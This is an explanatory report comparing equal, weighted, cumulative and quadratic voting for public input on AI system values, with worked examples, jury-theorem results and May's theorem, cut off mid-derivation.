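# Voting methods for collective decisions about AI values: equal, weighted, self-weighted and cumulative votes compared

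## What people vote on, and how the ballots differ

A voting method is a rule that turns many people's ballots into one decision. Parliaments and company meetings have long used such rules, and AI developers and researchers have begun using them to let groups of people help decide how AI systems should behave. These decisions concern values, such as what a chatbot should say or an image generator should show when informed people disagree. The organiser must also choose how to count the votes, and the same people with the same opinions can reach opposite decisions under different counting methods.

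The familiar method gives everyone one equal vote. The alternatives either give some people's votes more weight than others' or give each person a fixed number of votes to distribute as they like.

### What the questions look like

A typical question is whether a chatbot should voice political opinions. Someone who asks about abortion law, for example, might get the case for one side or a short account of both. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers of this kind on 20 divisive issues, one answer per issue. Some answers argued for one side, while others gave each side a paragraph and closed with a sentence on the trade-offs. The two camps approved of the balanced answers almost equally, with an average gap below 5%, and approval was less than 10% lower than for answers that took the rater's own side. Participants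 didn't vote, but if they had been given a ballot listing only the two one-sided answers, one side would have lost even though a balanced answer would have satisfied both nearly as well.

How an image generator should depict a nurse is a different sort of dispute, because the request usually doesn't specify the nurse's sex and the software has to choose. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, distinguish three standards: matching the real proportions of men and women in the job, showing equal numbers, and deliberately over-representing the rarer sex. They showed 719 Americans eleven images of ten people each, ranging from no women to ten, and asked which mix was appropriate. People chose mixes close to what they believed the real one to be. On average, participants thought that about 24% of nurses were men, and they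 wanted the images to show a share somewhat closer to half.

Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, took a neighbouring question to an actual vote, in randomised trials on a platform called Inclusive.AI. The starting point was the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO", and people voted on four ways to update the image generator:

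- leave the model as it is
- use additional information about the user
- track the user's preferences and apply them
- add specific flags or tags to requests

The options were product features. None of them set the share of men or women, so a voter who cared only about that share had to guess which feature would produce it.

A small difference in wording can change whether a person supports a proposal. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark for how language models influence their users' views, includes proposals on which sources a chatbot should use when it explains the trade-offs on a topic. One would have it draw on organisations in the user's own country, whatever their human rights records. Another is nearly identical but makes an exception for perspectives that conflict with fundamental human rights, so a person could reasonably support one and oppose the other.

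Many questions do not fit a yes or no. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) first had AI agents, each standing in for a simulated person, draft policy statements together. The agents agreed as early as they could, and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the wording. The study then switched to dividing a fixed budget among four priorities. For AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, data minimisation and personal ownership of data. Disagreement appeared because giving more to one priority left less for the others. Vote budgets similarly make people give something up.

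Votes can shape an AI system in more than one way. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes two that developers already use. In the first, people compare individual answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. In the second, people supply general principles for a written list, which Anthropic calls a constitution, and the developer trains the model to follow it.

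### Who votes, and whether the result binds anyone

Conitzer and colleagues take the stakeholders of an AI system to be the people it will affect, and say its developers would ideally consider all of their preferences. For a widely used chatbot, that means a huge number of people, including some who never use it. Small children and animals may need someone to speak for them. Since organisers can't consult everyone, they can draw a representative sample, let stakeholders elect representatives, or let them delegate their say to others. Organisers need to decide who votes before they choose a ballot, because careful counting can't make up for leaving out the people a decision harms most.

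A vote is binding if the developer has committed beforehand to carry out the result, and advisory if the developer can decline. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an advisory exercise in which about 1,000 people ranked chatbot answers. The company then internally reviewed proposals drawn from these rankings, adopting some and deferring or setting aside others. The counting method matters even when a vote is advisory, because it determines what advice the developer receives.

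### The ballots

Under one-person-one-vote, each person casts one vote of equal weight on each question, and the side with more votes wins.

In weighted voting, some people's votes count for more than others', and someone other than the voter sets the weights. An organiser might base them on competence, which is how likely a voter is to judge a question correctly, where it has a correct answer. The weights might instead depend on stake, which is how much a decision affects a person's interests, whatever that person says about it. Conitzer and colleagues mention that developers might want to give more weight to experienced or highly rated evaluators, and to account for some evaluators' influence on others. They also note that weighted voting violates anonymity, a property that voting theorists value. A voting method is anonymous if any two voters can swap ballots before handing them in without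 changing the result.

Self-weighted voting lets each voter decide how much their own vote counts on each question, normally from an equal budget. The method is still anonymous, since everyone starts with the same budget and a ballot counts the same whoever submits it. Voters will usually divide their budget by intensity, meaning how much they care about the outcome of one question compared with others. Intensity can differ from stake. For example, a blind person has a large stake in whether a chatbot describes photographs accurately, even if they have never thought about it.

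Cumulative voting is the simplest self-weighted ballot. Each voter gets the same budget of votes and may put them all on one option or question or spread them across several. Each vote uses the same amount of the budget, however many the voter puts in one place. Putting all or most of the budget in one place is called concentration, or plumping.

Storable votes adapt this idea to a series of yes/no decisions by letting voters save unused votes for later. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey describe the intended effect as people casting more votes on the decisions that matter most to them, which makes them more likely to win those and lose the rest. When the decisions come one after another, voters also have to guess what is coming, and may regret using all their votes early.

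Quadratic voting gives each voter a budget of credits. Casting v votes on a question takes v squared credits, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9. Each additional vote on the same question therefore takes more credits than the one before. Like cumulative voting, quadratic voting lets voters decide how to weight the questions, but it makes concentrating votes much less effective. A voter who spreads nine credits evenly over three questions casts about 5.2 votes in total, while one who puts all nine on a single question casts 3. Under cumulative voting, the total is the same either way.

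Bradley and Thompson (2012), in *A (mainly epistemic) case for multiple-vote majority rule*, propose a ballot that resembles cumulative voting but is meant to help the group reach correct answers. Each voter spreads a budget of votes over several true-or-false questions, putting more votes on the questions they know most about, regardless of how much they care about each one. The method depends on voters knowing where they are competent and wanting the truth more than they want to win.

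The literature does not use these names consistently. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) use "weighted voting" for a ballot on which people divide tokens among options and every vote takes the same number of tokens. This report calls that cumulative voting. In two of their four experimental conditions, 20% of participants received 80% of the tokens. Those conditions are weighted voting as this report defines it, because the organisers decided who had more.

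### Nine voters and three questions

Suppose nine people vote on three rules for a voice assistant. Question A is whether the assistant may imitate regional accents. Six voters mildly favour Yes because they think it would be fun. The other three speak with such accents and strongly favour No. Questions B and C are about matters such as how long the assistant keeps recordings. The six care equally about all three questions, while the other three voters care only about A.

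With one vote each, Yes wins question A by 6 to 3.

If each person instead has three cumulative votes, and the six cast one on each question while the three cast all of theirs on A, "No" wins on A by 9 votes to 6. The three then have no votes left for B and C, so the six decide those questions alone.

Suppose each person has nine quadratic credits and spends them in the same pattern. Each of the six yes voters puts three credits on A, which gives the square root of three, or about 1.73 votes, for a total of about 10.4. Each of the three no voters puts all nine credits on A, which gives three votes, for a total of 9, so yes wins.

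Finally, an organiser could return to single votes but count the votes of the three most affected voters 2.5 times each. "No" then wins by 7.5 to 6.

| Method | Votes on A per Yes voter | Votes on A per No voter | Result on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-person-one-vote | 1 | 1 | Yes, 6 to 3 |
| Cumulative voting | 1 | 3 | No, 9 to 6 |
| Quadratic voting | 1.73 | 3 | Yes, 10.4 to 9 |
| Weighted voting | 1 | 2.5 | No, 7.5 to 6 |

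There are twice as many Yes voters as No voters, so No wins only if each No voter casts more than twice as many votes on A as each Yes voter. That ratio is 3 under cumulative voting, 2.5 under outside weights and 1.73 under quadratic voting, so No wins under the first two only. The size of the credit budget does not change the result, because doubling everyone's credits would raise both totals in the same proportion.

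The quadratic result is less secure than it looks in the table, for two reasons. First, if the organisers allow only whole votes, a voter who spreads nine credits across all three questions can buy two votes on each of two questions and one on the other. Yes still wins by 10 to 9 if four of the six Yes voters give A two votes and the other two give it one, but No wins by 9 to 6 if all six give A only one. Second, the example assumes that people spend their credits the same way when the prices change, and real voters might not. The third vote on A costs five credits, and a No voter who cared even a little about B and C would be tempted to buy one vote on B and two on C instead.

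### Accuracy, manipulation and participation

Accuracy has two meanings in this field. When a question has a correct answer, such as whether a given safety warning reduces the number of people who follow dangerous advice, an accurate method is one that usually finds it, and voters' competence should count. When a question has no correct answer, an accurate method is one that chooses what benefits people most in total, so the strength of their interests matters. Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, use the term "Problem of Intensity" for the difficulty of treating everyone equally while letting an intense minority win if, but only if, the majority's preferences are weak.

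Applying this second meaning to the accent question requires knowing how much each person gains or loses. Suppose a Yes gives each of the six one unit of benefit and takes some larger amount from each of the three. If each of the three loses 2.2 units, their total loss is 6.6 and the six gain 6, so No is the better result, which cumulative voting and the outside weights produce. If each loses 1.8 units, the total loss is only 5.4, so Yes is better, which one-person-one-vote and quadratic voting produce. No method gives the better result in both cases, at least if people spend their budgets as the example assumes. The ballots also don't reveal the actual size of the loss. With equal budgets, they show how much someone cares about A compared with B and C, so a person with few strong feelings about anything can put as many votes on A as a person whose daily life depends on it.

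Many real questions mix the two meanings. A voter who thinks pictures of nurses should match reality has taken a position on values, but needs to know the facts about nurses to apply it, and may have them wrong. Some democratic theorists would reject both standards because they think a collective decision is right only if the procedure was fair, and that a fair procedure is enough. On that view, a voting method should be judged by how it treats voters, not by how accurate its results are.

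Manipulation means gaining an advantage through a misleading ballot, a coalition, fake identities or control of the agenda. Strategic voting means casting a ballot that misstates one's views to get a better result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with ratings from 0 to 10. An evaluator thinks a chatbot's answer deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6 each. An honest 3 would make the average 5, but entering 0 lowers it to 4, closer to the 3 the evaluator thinks the answer deserves.

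In the nine-voter example, two of the six Yes voters could agree under cumulative voting to each put all three of their votes on A, although they care no more about it than about B and C. Yes would then win by 10 to 9. One person could also change the result by running several voter accounts, which is known as a Sybil attack. Under quadratic voting, a No voter who opened one extra account would add three votes and No would win by 12 to 10.4, whereas under one-person-one-vote the No side would need four extra accounts. Controlling the agenda can be just as effective and much harder to notice. The minority's win under cumulative voting depended on the majority spending votes on B and C. If the organiser takes those questions off the ballot, everyone spends the whole budget on A, and Yes wins by 18 to 9 under both cumulative and quadratic voting.

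Participation covers turnout, abstention on single questions, the effort of voting and the sense of having a say. Anthis and colleagues identify low voting rates and people's limited time for research as persistent problems in democratic decisions, and AI policy will probably face them too because it is technical. They propose letting AI agents deliberate on people's behalf, but most of the 746 people who tried this preferred to take part themselves. Many people will therefore make an effort to be heard, and a method that spares them the work may take away something they value.

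People's sense of having a say also depends on what they expect to happen after the vote. One disabled participant in the nurse-and-CEO vote told Sharma and colleagues of doubts that developers would do the right thing once they faced commercial needs and time constraints.

Comparing abstentions across methods requires care. Under one-person-one-vote, a blank usually means that the voter was indifferent, unsure or tired. Under a vote budget, it can also mean that the voter has a view but is saving votes for a question that matters more to them. Even if the three No voters had cared a little about B and C, they might have left both blank to win on A, and their ballots would have looked the same.

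## Mathematical results on finding the correct answer

Some questions about AI behaviour, such as whether a safety warning works, have correct answers even if nobody knows them when people vote. Each vote on such a question is evidence about the answer, and mathematicians have worked out how to combine the votes so that the group is right as often as possible. Depending on the conditions, the best method gives people equal votes or very unequal ones.

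### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet studied groups that choose between two answers by majority vote. He assumed that every voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right, and that voters err independently, so one person's mistake makes another's no more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as voters join (in pairs, to avoid ties), and this likelihood approaches certainty as the group grows, a result known as the Condorcet jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the correct answer, where more tosses make it more likely that most land on that answer.

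When voters are barely better than chance, a majority vote is reliable only in a very large group. Bradley and Thompson calculate that if each voter is right with probability 0.51, the majority is right with probability 0.53 in a group of 15, 0.74 in a group of 1,005 and 0.98 in a group of 10,005. If each voter is right with probability 0.49, the figures are 0.47, 0.26 and 0.02, so a larger group is less likely to be right.

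The theorem extends to ballots with more than two options, where voters only need to be more likely to pick the correct option than any single wrong one. With four options, a large enough group will almost always find the correct one even if each voter picks it 40% of the time and each wrong option 20% of the time.

### How much weight a better judge deserves

Condorcet assumed that all voters are equally competent. Suppose instead that five people vote on whether the warning works, and that one of them, an expert, is right with probability 0.9, while the other four are each right with probability 0.6. Under one-person-one-vote, the correct answer wins if the expert and at least two of the others are right (0.9 × 0.821), or if the expert is wrong and at least three of the others are right (0.1 × 0.475). The group is therefore right with probability of about 0.79, which is lower than the expert's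 0.9.

If voters err independently and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. This gives the expert a weight of 2.20 and each of the other four 0.41. The four together have only about 1.62, so the expert always decides, and the group is right with probability 0.90. It would take six people who are each right with probability 0.6, all in agreement, to outweigh the expert.

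The weights use logarithms so that adding up votes combines the evidence correctly. The expert is right nine times for every mistake, so a Yes from the expert makes Yes nine times as likely as No. Each No from the other four voters divides that ratio by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), so if all four say No, Yes is still about 1.8 times as likely. Logarithms turn this multiplication and division into addition and subtraction. A voter who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their Yes counts as a No.

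Organisers rarely know anyone's true competence, but rough estimates can be enough. *Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) gives an example with five experts, who are right with probabilities 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The group is right with probability 0.82 under equal weights and 0.90 under optimal ones. Suppose an organiser who is right only 60% of the time rates the experts by how often they agree with the organiser's own answers. The best expert is then rated 0.58 instead of 0.9, and the others are underrated too. The group is still right with probability 0.898, because the ratings rank the experts correctly and the best expert is outvoted only when all the others disagree. An organiser who was wrong more often than right would seriously reduce the group's accuracy by giving the good experts negative weights.

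Weighting votes by competence adds little accuracy when voters are about equally competent. For example, if two people are each right with probability 0.6, a third should decide alone only if that person's probability is above about 0.69. Between 0.6 and 0.69, a simple majority of the three is the best possible rule. Abramowitz and Mattei report simulations by Baharad and colleagues in which optimal weights did not do much better than equal ones, and the difference depended on how widely competence varied.

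The weights also have a political drawback. The main worry in *One person, one weight* is that they can give a competent minority too much power. In the group of five, the four less competent people could all abstain without changing any result.

### Letting voters place their own weights

Bradley and Thompson proposed multiple-vote majority rule to get much of this accuracy without an organiser who grades people. In their simulation, a group faces five true-or-false questions and each person has five votes. Competence varies by person and by question. When mean competence is 0.51, each person's competence levels on the five questions are about 0.14, 0.30, 0.51, 0.72 and 0.88, in an order that differs between people. A fifth of the group is at each level on every question, so each person is in the most competent fifth on one question.

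The simulated voters divide their votes in one of two ways. Under the cautious split, they give each question votes in proportion to their chance of being right on it. After rounding, this gives 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 votes, from their weakest question to their strongest. Under the concentrated split, they ignore every question on which they are more likely to be wrong than right and divide their votes among the rest in proportion to the log-odds weights. This gives 0, 0, 0, 2 and 3 votes.

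For 15 voters, the chances of a correct verdict are as follows.

| Method | One question, mean 0.51 | All five, mean 0.51 | One question, mean 0.49 | All five, mean 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Majority of the most competent fifth | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Optimal weights | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Cautious split | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
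| Concentrated split | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Under simple majority, six of the 15 votes on any question come from people who are usually wrong about it. Under the concentrated split, three people cast three votes each, three more cast two each, and the other nine cast none, so every vote comes from someone with a 0.72 or 0.88 chance of being right. Optimal weights do slightly better only because they give negative weights to people who are usually wrong, which reverses their votes. If the organiser sets those weights to zero, the group's chance of answering one question correctly falls to 0.97, the same as under the concentrated split.

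The columns for all five questions matter when a policy depends on several facts. Suppose a warning is worth adding only if five claims about it are true. The organiser could hold a vote on each claim, or ask a single question about whether all five hold. If all five are true, a person who judges each claim correctly with probability 0.51 will recognise this only about 3% of the time, and a vote on the single question becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows. Bradley and Thompson therefore take separate votes and combine the results.

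The size of these gains depends heavily on how competence varies. Bradley and Thompson describe their model as intentionally crude, and in it two-fifths of the people voting on any question are less likely to be right than a coin toss. Suppose the five competence levels were instead 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and people still cast either 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 votes or 0, 0, 0, 2 and 3. The probability that 15 voters choose correctly would then be 0.83 with the first pattern and 0.82 with the second, against 0.79 by simple majority. Multiple votes would still help, but a gain of four percentage points might not justify a more complicated ballot.

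### Equal budgets and abstention

Equal budgets also cannot reflect differences in overall competence. If the expert in the group of five were right with probability 0.9 on every question, and the others with probability 0.6 on every question, nobody would have a reason to favour one question. They would all spread their votes evenly, and the group would again be right with probability 0.79.

The less competent voters could fix this by holding some votes back. If everyone had 100 votes per question and the four people at 0.6 cast only 18 each, the expert's 100 would outweigh their 72 and the group's accuracy would reach 0.90. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) proves that voters can reach the best possible result through this kind of partial abstention, even when some of them rely on the same evidence. The proof assumes that voters know enough about how strong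 each piece of evidence is and how many others have it, which is much more demanding than knowing which questions they are best at.

The concentrated split can require people to abstain altogether. Someone who is right 45% of the time on every question would cast no votes under it, but would cast five under the cautious split, and those votes would slightly harm the group. Bradley and Thompson accept that the concentrated split does not preserve equal participation. The problem didn't arise in their simulation because they gave every voter at least two questions on which they did better than chance.

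Abstaining can be the right choice for people who share the group's goal. In the model in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, less informed voters leave the decision to better informed ones, and the resulting participation is optimal even though the group never uses the abstainers' information. An organiser who also wants people to feel they had a say would be less satisfied with that outcome.

### Voters who make the same mistakes

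The theorems so far assume that voters' errors are independent, which secret ballots don't guarantee. People who never speak to each other may still have read the same article or learned the same way of thinking about a problem.

Suppose everyone relies on the same published study of safety warnings. Such a study supports the correct answer four times in five, and each reader is then right with probability 0.7. When the study is misleading, each reader is right with probability 0.3. Each person is therefore right 62% of the time overall. A majority vote of 15 such people is right about 77% of the time, and no group, however large, can do better than 80%, because most readers err together when the study is misleading. If their errors were independent, a large enough group would almost never be wrong.

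Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a jury theorem that replaces the assumption that voters are always competent with a weaker one, that easy questions are more common than equally misleading ones. Larger groups are still more likely to be right than smaller ones, but they remain fallible. Discussion before a vote has a mixed effect, because it makes people rely on more of the same sources but usually also makes each voter more competent.

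Shared errors are a bigger problem for weighted votes. Suppose three people who are each right with probability 0.8 always agree because they read the same study. Their log-odds weights add up to 4.2, enough to outvote an independent person who is right with probability 0.95 and has a weight of 2.9. The group is then right 80% of the time instead of 95%, because the formula counts one piece of evidence three times.

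Concentrating votes creates a similar risk. In the simulation with 15 voters, the three best judges of a question hold nine of the 15 votes on it. If they trained together and always agree, they decide it alone, and the chance of a correct verdict falls from 0.97 to 0.88. Bradley and Thompson expect that dropping the independence assumption would not change their main conclusions. They would be right in this case, since simple majority still does far worse, but only because the three are usually correct.

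### Knowing one's own competence

Multiple-vote majority rule also requires people to recognise which questions they are best at answering. Bradley and Thompson cite experiments by Kruger and Dunning on logic and humour, in which the worst performers overrated themselves and the best underrated themselves, but people with more ability still tended to rate themselves higher. This did not hold for grammar. The experiments compared different people on one subject, whereas the voting rule requires each person to compare their own ability across several subjects. Bradley and Thompson assume that people who can judge how they compare with others on one subject can also judge which subjects they are best at, which is plausible but a separate claim.

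A group does much worse if the assumption fails. Suppose each of the 15 voters puts three votes on their worst question, mistaking it for their best, and two on their second-best. The chance of a correct verdict then drops to 0.17, compared with 0.54 under simple majority. Such a complete reversal is unlikely across a whole ballot, but it could happen on a single question where a common misconception makes people confident. Bradley and Thompson reply that evolution would not have left people with self-knowledge that is normally this poor. Even if that is true of everyday judgments, it is weak evidence about questions on software that did not exist a few years ago.

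One objection is that people who know their own competence and only want the truth should tell each other how competent they are and use the optimal weights. Bradley and Thompson answer that setting optimal weights takes more knowledge than spreading a budget of votes well. To spread the budget, a voter only has to rank the questions by their own competence. To set optimal weights, the group needs to know how much more reliable one person is than another, and pooling everyone's private rankings doesn't provide that. If people did know each other's competence and opinions, they would adjust their views accordingly and might hardly need to vote.

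### Voters who want the group to be right

The results above assume that people vote to help the group find the truth. Voters who care more about winning will put their votes on the questions where they have the most at stake, regardless of how much they know. The way they divide their vote budget then mainly reflects how much they care about each question. If people cared most about the questions they understood least, the result would resemble the one for the mistaken voters above.

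People who want only a correct decision may still have a reason to vote against their own judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a juror on a panel of nine who believes the defendant is guilty. The juror's vote matters only if the other eight are split evenly, and in that case four competent colleagues believe the defendant is innocent. That makes guilt less certain, so the juror may vote to acquit. If everyone reasons this way, a jury whose members all believe the defendant is guilty acquits unanimously.

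This reasoning works only if the other jurors vote sincerely, so it fails if every juror follows it. It is also unlikely to matter much in a large public vote, where the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small that even a slight preference for honesty outweighs the expected gain from voting strategically.

### Track records, tests and Mill's extra votes

An organiser who wants to weight people by competence could use their past votes. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (Haghtalab, Noothigattu and Procaccia, 2017) studies a group that makes a long series of decisions and learns after each one how well it turned out. The paper compares the group's average result with that of the voter who had the best record in hindsight. It proves that, for any voting rule, an organiser can choose weights so that any shortfall against that voter shrinks towards zero.

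How quickly the shortfall shrinks depends on the feedback. If the organiser learns how every option would have turned out, making four times as many decisions halves the guaranteed maximum shortfall. Often the organiser will learn only about the option the group chose. For example, a developer that adds a warning can measure what happens next, but would need an experiment to learn what would have happened without it. With only this feedback, a group of 100 needs roughly 100 times as many decisions for the same guarantee. Both guarantees are only for matching the group's best member, and a well-weighted group can do better.

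The guarantee also requires an element of randomness, in either the weights or the voting rule. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that no such guarantee is possible if the organiser calculates fixed weights from past performance and uses a voting rule that doesn't involve chance. A tiny change in the weights can take one side from just over half to just under it and reverse the decision. Fixed weights can work if the voting rule is random, for instance if it scores the options and then draws one with a probability proportional to its score. Either way, the organiser would have to explain to voters why chance played a part.

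If nobody ever learns the correct answer, the organiser can't rate people by their track record and needs another method. Abramowitz and Mattei list methods that rate people by how often they agree with the majority, or by how they assess each other. If most people share a misconception, rating them by agreement with the majority gives less weight to those who avoided it.

Education is an older substitute. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that nearly every adult should have a vote but that people with better judgment should have more than one. He proposed to identify them by occupation, university degrees and voluntary examinations. He rejected wealth as a criterion and insisted that the holders of extra votes must never be able to outvote everyone else. Some governments did give extra votes for wealth. Haghtalab and colleagues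 describe a late nineteenth-century Belgian system that gave three votes to men who were both educated and wealthy, and an 1866 Swedish system that gave some very rich voters as many as 5,000.

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people are more competent than others but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. People given less power could therefore reasonably object. Estlund also argues that people who pass a test of expertise may differ from others in ways that bias their judgment. For example, an examination in speech technology might select people who understand voice assistants well but have never heard one mock the way they speak. Giving them extra votes would then amplify their shared error. An organiser could adjust the weights so that the people who pass match the public in age, sex and class, but this would not correct for differences that nobody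 thought to measure.

Weights unrelated to competence can be worse than equal ones. Tsoukalas and Falk (2018), in *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing*, analyse online platforms where a person's vote counts in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. They find that this weighting generally discourages truthful voting and makes the results less accurate, unless users are strategic enough to account for how the platform counts votes. Accuracy also falls as holdings become more unequal.

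### Quadratic costs and shared goals

The usual argument for the rising price of votes under quadratic voting concerns people who want different things, and it doesn't apply to people who want the same thing but know different amounts. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas, 2025) shows this with two voters who buy votes at a real cost to themselves.

Suppose one voter is right with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6, and each gains 10 units if the group decides correctly. If the less informed voter has already bought one vote, the better informed voter needs two to outvote them. Doing so raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.3, which is worth 3 units to the better informed voter. If votes cost 1 unit each, two votes cost 2 units, so the better informed voter buys them. Under quadratic costs, two votes cost 4 units, so the better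 informed voter doesn't buy them and the less informed voter decides.

The group can also settle on the better outcome, in which only the informed voter buys a vote. That outcome is stable under both kinds of cost, but for some values of information and stakes, quadratic costs also make a worse outcome stable. The result does not depend on how ties are broken. According to *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance*, the best method depends on how information and stakes are spread among voters.

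One-person-one-vote sometimes finds the correct answer more often than either kind of vote buying. Benhaim and colleagues prove that, with three voters, buying votes can improve on a simple majority only if the best informed voter is right more often than the majority of the three. Having to buy votes also gives people a reason to rely on others to vote. As more votes come in, the chance that one more will change the result becomes too small to justify buying it, so the group loses much of the benefit of its size.

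Organisers of votes on AI values would usually hand out free credits instead of selling votes, which changes the problem. If everyone in the 15-voter simulation used quadratic credits to cast votes in the ratio of 2 to 3 on their two best questions, the group would reach the same 0.97 as before, because everyone's totals would shrink equally. But since each extra vote on a question takes more credits than the last, people might spread their credits across more questions, which would give their weaker judgments more weight.

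### Whether value questions have correct answers

These results apply only to questions with a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. The question of whether people are more likely to heed a short warning clearly has such an answer, but the question of whether a chatbot should argue for one side of a moral dispute may not.

Some philosophers hold that there are moral facts, which people can get right or wrong. Others think that moral judgments express attitudes and that no fact could make them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that jury theorems don't require full moral realism. If a society has constructed shared standards, for example, voters can be right or wrong about what those standards require. The encyclopedia also argues that in politics the bigger problem is often an ambiguous question. People deciding how an image generator should depict nurses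 might be judging what would be fair, what would be accurate or what most users would like, and a group can't answer all three questions correctly with one vote.

Even if nothing is correct for everyone, each person can be right or wrong about their own interests. Suppose a rule would benefit 60 people out of 100, and everyone judges their own interest correctly with probability 0.7. About 54 of the 100 will vote for it, so a majority vote usually picks what benefits most people. If the 60 are right only 55% of the time, while the 40 who would lose are right 95% of the time, only about 35 people vote for the rule and it fails. Better information would help this group, but extra votes for experts might not, because knowing about chatbots doesn't mean knowing what is good for each user. Counting every vote equally also ignores how much each person gains or loses.

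The case for weighting votes by competence applies only to the factual part of each decision. An organiser could ask specialists what share of nurses are men, then give everyone an equal vote on whether images should match that share. The factual part is harder to separate from the value judgement when the organiser asks whether a rule would reduce harm, because people have to agree on what counts as harm before anyone can be competent at measuring it.

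## Mathematical results on strength of preference

People who agree on the facts may still want different things from an AI system. The usual benchmark for such questions is the greatest total benefit, which requires comparing one person's gain with another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Kenneth Arrow, a founder of modern voting theory, thought such comparisons had no meaning. Anyone who agrees with him can judge voting methods by the fairness of their procedures, but not by total benefit.

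Most of the models below assume that people care about a question exactly as much as it affects them, so intensity and stake are the same.

### When a simple majority gives the greatest benefit

Suppose 60 people want a chatbot to use humour by default and 40 don't. If everyone has the same stake, using humour gives the greater total benefit. Not using it would be better only if the 40 cared, on average, more than 1.5 times (60 ÷ 40) as much as the 60. This threshold rises to nine times in a 90–10 split and falls to about 1.04 times in a 51–49 split.

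The majority is therefore more likely to be wrong when the vote is close, but a mistake then usually does less harm. If the 49 have an average stake of 1.1 and the 51 have a stake of 1, letting the majority win gives up 53.9 units of benefit to gain 51. If 40 people have a stake of 5 and 60 have a stake of 1, it gives up 200 to gain 60. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, accept that one-person-one-vote is fair in that it gives everyone an equal chance to influence the outcome. They object that it gives no extra weight to people with stronger interests, which leads to what they call the tyranny of the majority.

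One-person-one-vote does well when people's stakes are unrelated to which side they are on. In a large group, the average stakes of the two sides will then be close, and the majority will be wrong only in very close votes. In the simplest case, where everyone has the same stake and is equally likely beforehand to favour either option, the Rae–Taylor theorem shows that no other method gives a voter a higher expected benefit.

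Low turnout can also help an intense minority. *Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey, 2010) gives the example of a 40% minority with high stakes facing a 60% majority with low ones. If the whole minority votes and more than a third of the majority doesn't, the minority wins.

### May's theorem

A well-known defence of one-person-one-vote doesn't mention benefit at all. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, set four conditions for a choice between two options:

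- The method gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- It treats voters alike (anonymity).
- It treats the options alike, so if every voter switches sides, the result switches too (neutrality).
- If an option is winning or tied and a voter moves towards it, that option wins (positive responsiveness).

May proved that simple majority rule is the only method that meets all four conditions. The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side matters. If the two sides are equal and every voter switches, the numbers stay the same, so the result must too. But neutrality requires the result to switch with the voters, and only a tie meets both requirements. Positive responsiveness then means that one more vote for either side breaks the tie in its favor, and that further votes for that side can't undo this.

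Hansen (2009) gives voting methods that each break just one of May's conditions. Counting one person's vote twice breaks anonymity, requiring a two-thirds majority for one of the options breaks neutrality, and requiring unanimity breaks positive responsiveness.

May's theorem assumes that voters report only which option they prefer, or that they are indifferent, so it doesn't cover vote budgets. Under a vote budget, two groups with identical opinions on a question can reach different results because they spread their votes differently across the other questions. The theorem is a strong argument for one-person-one-vote if organisers have already decided to ignore strength of preference, but it doesn't justify that decision.

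The theorem also covers only two options. With three or more, several methods meet the same conditions, including some that use rankings. *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (2006) extends the conditions to support plurality rule, where each person votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins.

### How a voter spends a budget

For a voter who wants the best result, the value of a vote is the chance that it decides the question multiplied by what the voter would gain from winning. If a voter would gain 4 from winning question A and 3 from winning question B, and each vote has the same small chance p of deciding either question, then the value of a vote is 4p on A and 3p on B.

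Under cumulative voting, if a voter's stakes are 4 on A and 3 on B, each vote on A is worth 4p and each vote on B is worth 3p, however many votes the voter has already cast. A voter with seven votes therefore gains most by putting all of them on A, for an expected gain of 28p. Dividing them 4 and 3, in proportion to the stakes, gives only 25p. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (Ford, 2018) describes cumulative voting as a way to express strength of preference, in which someone who likes one candidate twice as much as another can give them 7 and 3 votes out of ten, or more precisely 67 and 33 out of 100. Dividing votes this way weakens voters' influence where they care most. The best ballot is seven votes on A and none on B whether the stakes are 4 and 3 or 100 and 1.

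Quadratic voting changes this because of its rising prices. A small fraction of a vote costs credits at a rate of 2a when the voter already has a votes on A, and at a rate of 2b when they have b votes on B. The voter should keep moving credits until both questions give the same benefit per credit:

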